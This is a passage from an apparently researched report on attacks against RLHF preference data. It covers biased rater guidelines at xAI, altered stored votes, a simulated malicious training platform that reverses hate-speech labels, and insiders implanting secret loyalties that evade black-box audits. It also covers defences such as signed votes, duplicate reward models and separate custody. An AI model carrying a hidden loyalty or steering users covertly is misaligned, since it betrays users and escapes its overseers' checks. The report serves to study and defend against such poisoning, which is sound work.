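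To detect a coalition, the developer needs a consistent number for each account, but not the raters' names. If several vendors supply raters, they would have to coordinate their numbers. A number is also of little use unless the account has cast enough votes. In MultiPref, which identifies its raters, the lowest reliability scores mostly went to people who had judged very few comparisons.

### Removing honest raters by mistake

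Filtering can change what a model learns even without a coalition. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for raters who contradicted themselves in PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Contradictions were common. The median PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the near-identical pairs they rated. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

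Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half, so the filter raises the harm scores as well as reducing noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this produces a better reward model. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter doesn't appear to have removed a particular social group.

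Filtering raters for consistency could strengthen a coalition, because raters who follow a shared plan are likely to be very consistent. If a coalition makes up 5% of the pool and the filter drops half of the honest raters but no colluders, the coalition's share rises to 9.5%.

Filters that look for disagreement with the majority are more dangerous for minorities. Ten devout raters in a pool of a hundred might vote like everyone else except that they reject jokes about religion. In the data, they would look just like ten employees of an infant formula company who differ from the majority only on formula. Trusted experts could settle whether an answer about formula is accurate, but nobody has an answer key for whether a joke is offensive. Before dropping such a group, a developer would need evidence from outside the votes, such as whether its members share an employer or all joined in the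 same week.

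## Which attacks do not need the raters at all?

Most of the attacks described so far work through raters' votes. But other people write the raters' instructions, store the votes, and train the model on them. Any of these people can change the finished chatbot even if every rater is honest and independent.

### Writing the instructions

In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described an internal document that new raters at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had to review. xAI calls its raters tutors, and later that year it had about 1,500 of them, according to Futurism's *Fire in the Hole*. The document lists ten principles, including "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge", and tells tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture".

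The document also contains sample answers and the verdicts xAI wanted for them. One answer says that racism against white people is possible, then adds that its effects may differ from those of racism against marginalised groups. The document calls this "a violation of our principles" because the second part undermines what should have been "a hard yes".

xAI did not respond to Business Insider's requests for comment. Its founder, Elon Musk, has said publicly that he wants "a maximum truth-seeking AI" that favours truth over political correctness. Four workers felt that the training methods heavily prioritised right-wing beliefs, and one thought xAI's process for training tutors was designed to filter out left-leaning people. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". Little is known about what other companies tell their raters on such subjects, so the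 report doesn't show that xAI steers its raters more than its rivals do.

A guideline can affect scores far more than a coalition of raters can. Suppose 73% of raters prefer answer A, and a new instruction leads half of them to choose B. Support for A drops to 36.5%, and the score gap goes from 1 in A's favour to about 0.55 in B's. A coalition would need half the rater pool to have the same effect.

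Cross-checking then helps whoever wrote the instruction. With one rater per comparison, A still wins 36.5% of the time, but with a majority vote of 31 raters it wins only about 6%. Filters that drop raters who often disagree with the majority would remove the people who ignore the instruction. Replacing raters with AI judges doesn't avoid the problem, since CBS News describes both human reviewers and AI systems using developers' manuals as their marking scheme.

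### Open policy and hidden steering

Developers have to give raters some instructions, and a company may legitimately want a blunt chatbot or a cautious one. The main difference between such a policy and hidden steering is disclosure. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this.

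By that definition, xAI's guidance looks mostly like open policy, because Musk had advertised its general direction and a political outlook isn't quite the same as one actor's interests. But users couldn't see how raters were told to judge specific answers until reporters obtained the document. An unpublished instruction to favour one brand of infant formula, or to go easy on one executive, would clearly be hidden steering, even if the person who wrote it was entitled to write guidelines.

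The obvious control is to publish the guidelines, and some developers partly do. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes two published documents. Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude says the company doesn't want Claude to privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Both describe how the finished chatbot should behave, but a rater's instructions may contain much more. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI a score of zero on disclosure of its instructions to the people who produce its data.

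Publishing such norms lets outsiders check whether the chatbot follows them. Finke and Casper found that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators. Outsiders can use a finding like this to identify a broken promise, but not to tell whether anyone intended the bias.

A published instruction can still be unwise. In July 2025, xAI changed the public instructions it gives Grok directly, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok afterwards posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Because the instructions were public, reporters could point to a likely cause within days.

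### Changing a vote after the rater has cast it

If someone altered a stored vote, the rater would be best placed to notice. Wu tested how well raters notice such changes in another part of the study that flipped labels in HH-RLHF. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After ten of their choices, they saw a new page with one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain why. On four of those ten pages, the answer was the one they had rejected.

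Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, or at least unmentioned. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants didn't object to any of their four swaps. In 42 cases, the participant's explanation drew on the answer they had rejected. One participant had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

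So asking raters to review their past choices would be a weak check on any single vote, but it might still expose large-scale tampering. If someone reversed 212 votes, the number in the 2023 trigger experiment, and 9% of the affected raters objected, the developer would receive about 19 complaints. These would be informative only if people rarely disown choices they really made and someone collected the complaints in one place.

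The experiment doesn't show that raters would miss a swap if they could see both answers. The second page had no A or B label and no side-by-side view, and it asked participants to justify their choice, not to confirm it. In 69 cases their explanations matched the answer they had originally chosen, so they remembered something of it. Professional raters who can see both answers on screen might do much better. But in an ordinary pipeline, raters never see their stored votes again, so they couldn't notice a swap even if they remembered every vote.

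Digital signatures would protect the votes better than memory does. When a rater votes, their device would use a secret key to compute a code from the prompt, the two answers and the choice. Anyone could later check the code against the record, and changing the vote would break the match. The vendor must not hold the keys, or it could sign false votes. The votes also need consecutive numbers, because signatures alone can't show that someone deleted a vote.

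*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls for research into similar guarantees for data from outside suppliers such as Scale AI, including records of everyone who has handled the data. No developer is publicly known to sign individual ratings.

### Training software that edits the data

Many developers train their models with software that someone else wrote. TRL, an open-source library for RLHF, had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025, according to *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025). Entezami and Naseh simulated a malicious training platform that reverses some of its user's comparisons before training the reward model.

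The imaginary user wanted a chatbot that produces less hate speech, and supplied 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a quarter of which contained hate speech. The platform reversed between a quarter and all of the hate speech comparisons and left the rest unchanged. Reversing a quarter of them, about 6% of the whole dataset, lowered the accuracy of the two reward models by one and two percentage points. Reversing all of them lowered it by about three and seven. Chatbots trained with the corrupted reward models generally gave answers that a clean reward model scored lower, and the change was noticeable even when only a quarter of the hate speech comparisons were reversed.

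This is decent evidence that the attack is possible, but weak evidence about how well it would work on a current chatbot. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, the results varied between chatbots, and no people judged the answers.

The platform's position is more worrying than the results. Training software has access to the whole dataset, which the more efficient poisoning attacks needed and an ordinary rater lacks. Limiting each rater to 50 comparisons doesn't help, because the platform can alter every rater's comparisons.

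A developer can keep a separate copy of the original votes and compare it with the data used in training. But malicious software could change the data after this check, so it is more reliable to train a second reward model with unrelated software and compare the two models' outputs. Wu found that comparing a corrupted reward model with a clean one detected the corruption in 64% of cases when 10% of the labels were randomly corrupted, and in every case when 20% were. A small attack could still go undetected. No developer is known to train its reward models twice for this purpose.

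### The UltraFeedback bug

Ratings can also be corrupted by accident between collection and training. SourcePulse's *UltraFeedback by OpenBMB* describes a public preference dataset with 64,000 prompts and 256,000 answers, rated by GPT-4 rather than by people. In November 2023, dvsrepo (2023) reported a bug in the dataset's overall scores that affected the answers with the lowest ratings, in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*.

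Wu reports that correcting the ratings changed which answer was rated best in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release, even though the dataset was public and widely used. Far fewer people read a developer's private data, and a deliberate change to 0.5% of it would be much harder to notice.

An outside group could look for such problems by re-rating a random sample. *Helpful or Safe?* did something similar with 500 UltraFeedback items to test whether the dataset's labels reflect a single notion of quality.

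A sample of 500 can reveal large-scale tampering but not a careful attack. With raters who are right 75% of the time, the normal rate of agreement is 62.5%, as before. If someone has reversed half the votes at random, agreement drops to 50%, which is well outside the sample's margin of error of about four points. If someone has reversed 5%, agreement drops only to about 61%, which is within that margin.

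Comparing the training data with a separate copy of the votes would find every altered vote without new judgements. It can't detect a slanted guideline, because the original votes already follow it. Outside raters with their own instructions might reveal the slant, though the developer could reply that those raters just have different values.

Outsiders can re-rate UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF because both are public. They need the developer's permission to re-rate private data, and no large developer is known to have outsiders regularly re-rate a random sample. Stanford CRFM also gave xAI a score of zero on whether it names any independent party with direct access to its training data.

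### Insiders and hidden loyalties

An employee of the developer might be able to change the guidelines, the stored votes and the training software. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such insiders could do worse than promote a brand. Lamerton and Roger report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that the three consider AI models secretly loyal to an institution's leaders a key risk factor for a coup.

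Banerjee and Aarne explain why the later stages of training suit an insider. Most of the data used in these stages comes from private sources, so outsiders can rarely reach it. An insider can study the filters meant to catch bad data, and companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the web. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about senior executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

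Two incidents at xAI show that one employee's change can reach users. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's hidden instructions included "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (VentureBeat, *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*). xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). A few months later, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change by an employee and promised new review processes (*How to Prevent Woke AI*).

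Neither change involved raters or training, and users of the social network X noticed both. A loyalty trained into a model is harder to find because there is no written instruction that could leak. Lamerton and Roger trained one into small models and found that questioning the finished model rarely revealed it, but inspecting the training data did.

Researchers have worried about AI models with hidden goals for a decade, and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* starts from the objection that a hidden loyalty is therefore nothing new. One practical difference is that a loyalty has a beneficiary, which gives investigators somewhere to start. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, estimates that a developer should first test for loyalty to the interests of about 25 people, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes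 every technical insider with access to training.

It may also be hard to make the loyalty work as intended, because the model could learn something broader that reveals the attack, or later training could remove the loyalty. Banerjee takes both problems seriously but sees little evidence that the first will stop attackers. In their joint report, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models could not yet scheme persistently for someone, though they thought this might change soon. A cruder attack, such as an employee reversing a few thousand votes to promote a brand, doesn't depend on that ability and needs only the kind of access that several of the poisoning experiments assumed.

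Banerjee also suggests having models from different companies check one another's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have captured them all. This is the same cross-checking used with raters, applied to companies, and it gives little protection if the companies share a captured vendor. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, which would leave no comparable model to check its work.

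The most useful control against insiders is separate custody, where nobody who can change the data can also approve the change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people for every change to a dataset, copies in different places and a log of each processing step. The people who approve changes should also answer to different managers, or one executive could direct them all. An outside organisation could keep a digital fingerprint of the original votes, so that even the chief executive couldn't replace the votes unnoticed.

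These measures slow everyday work, which is one reason Banerjee and Aarne doubt that companies will adopt them without outside pressure. They describe the field as significantly underdeveloped. No developer is publicly known to keep its preference data under separate custody, and the review xAI promised concerned Grok's instructions. Banerjee is not confident that the leading companies have the monitoring and logging that would catch an insider.
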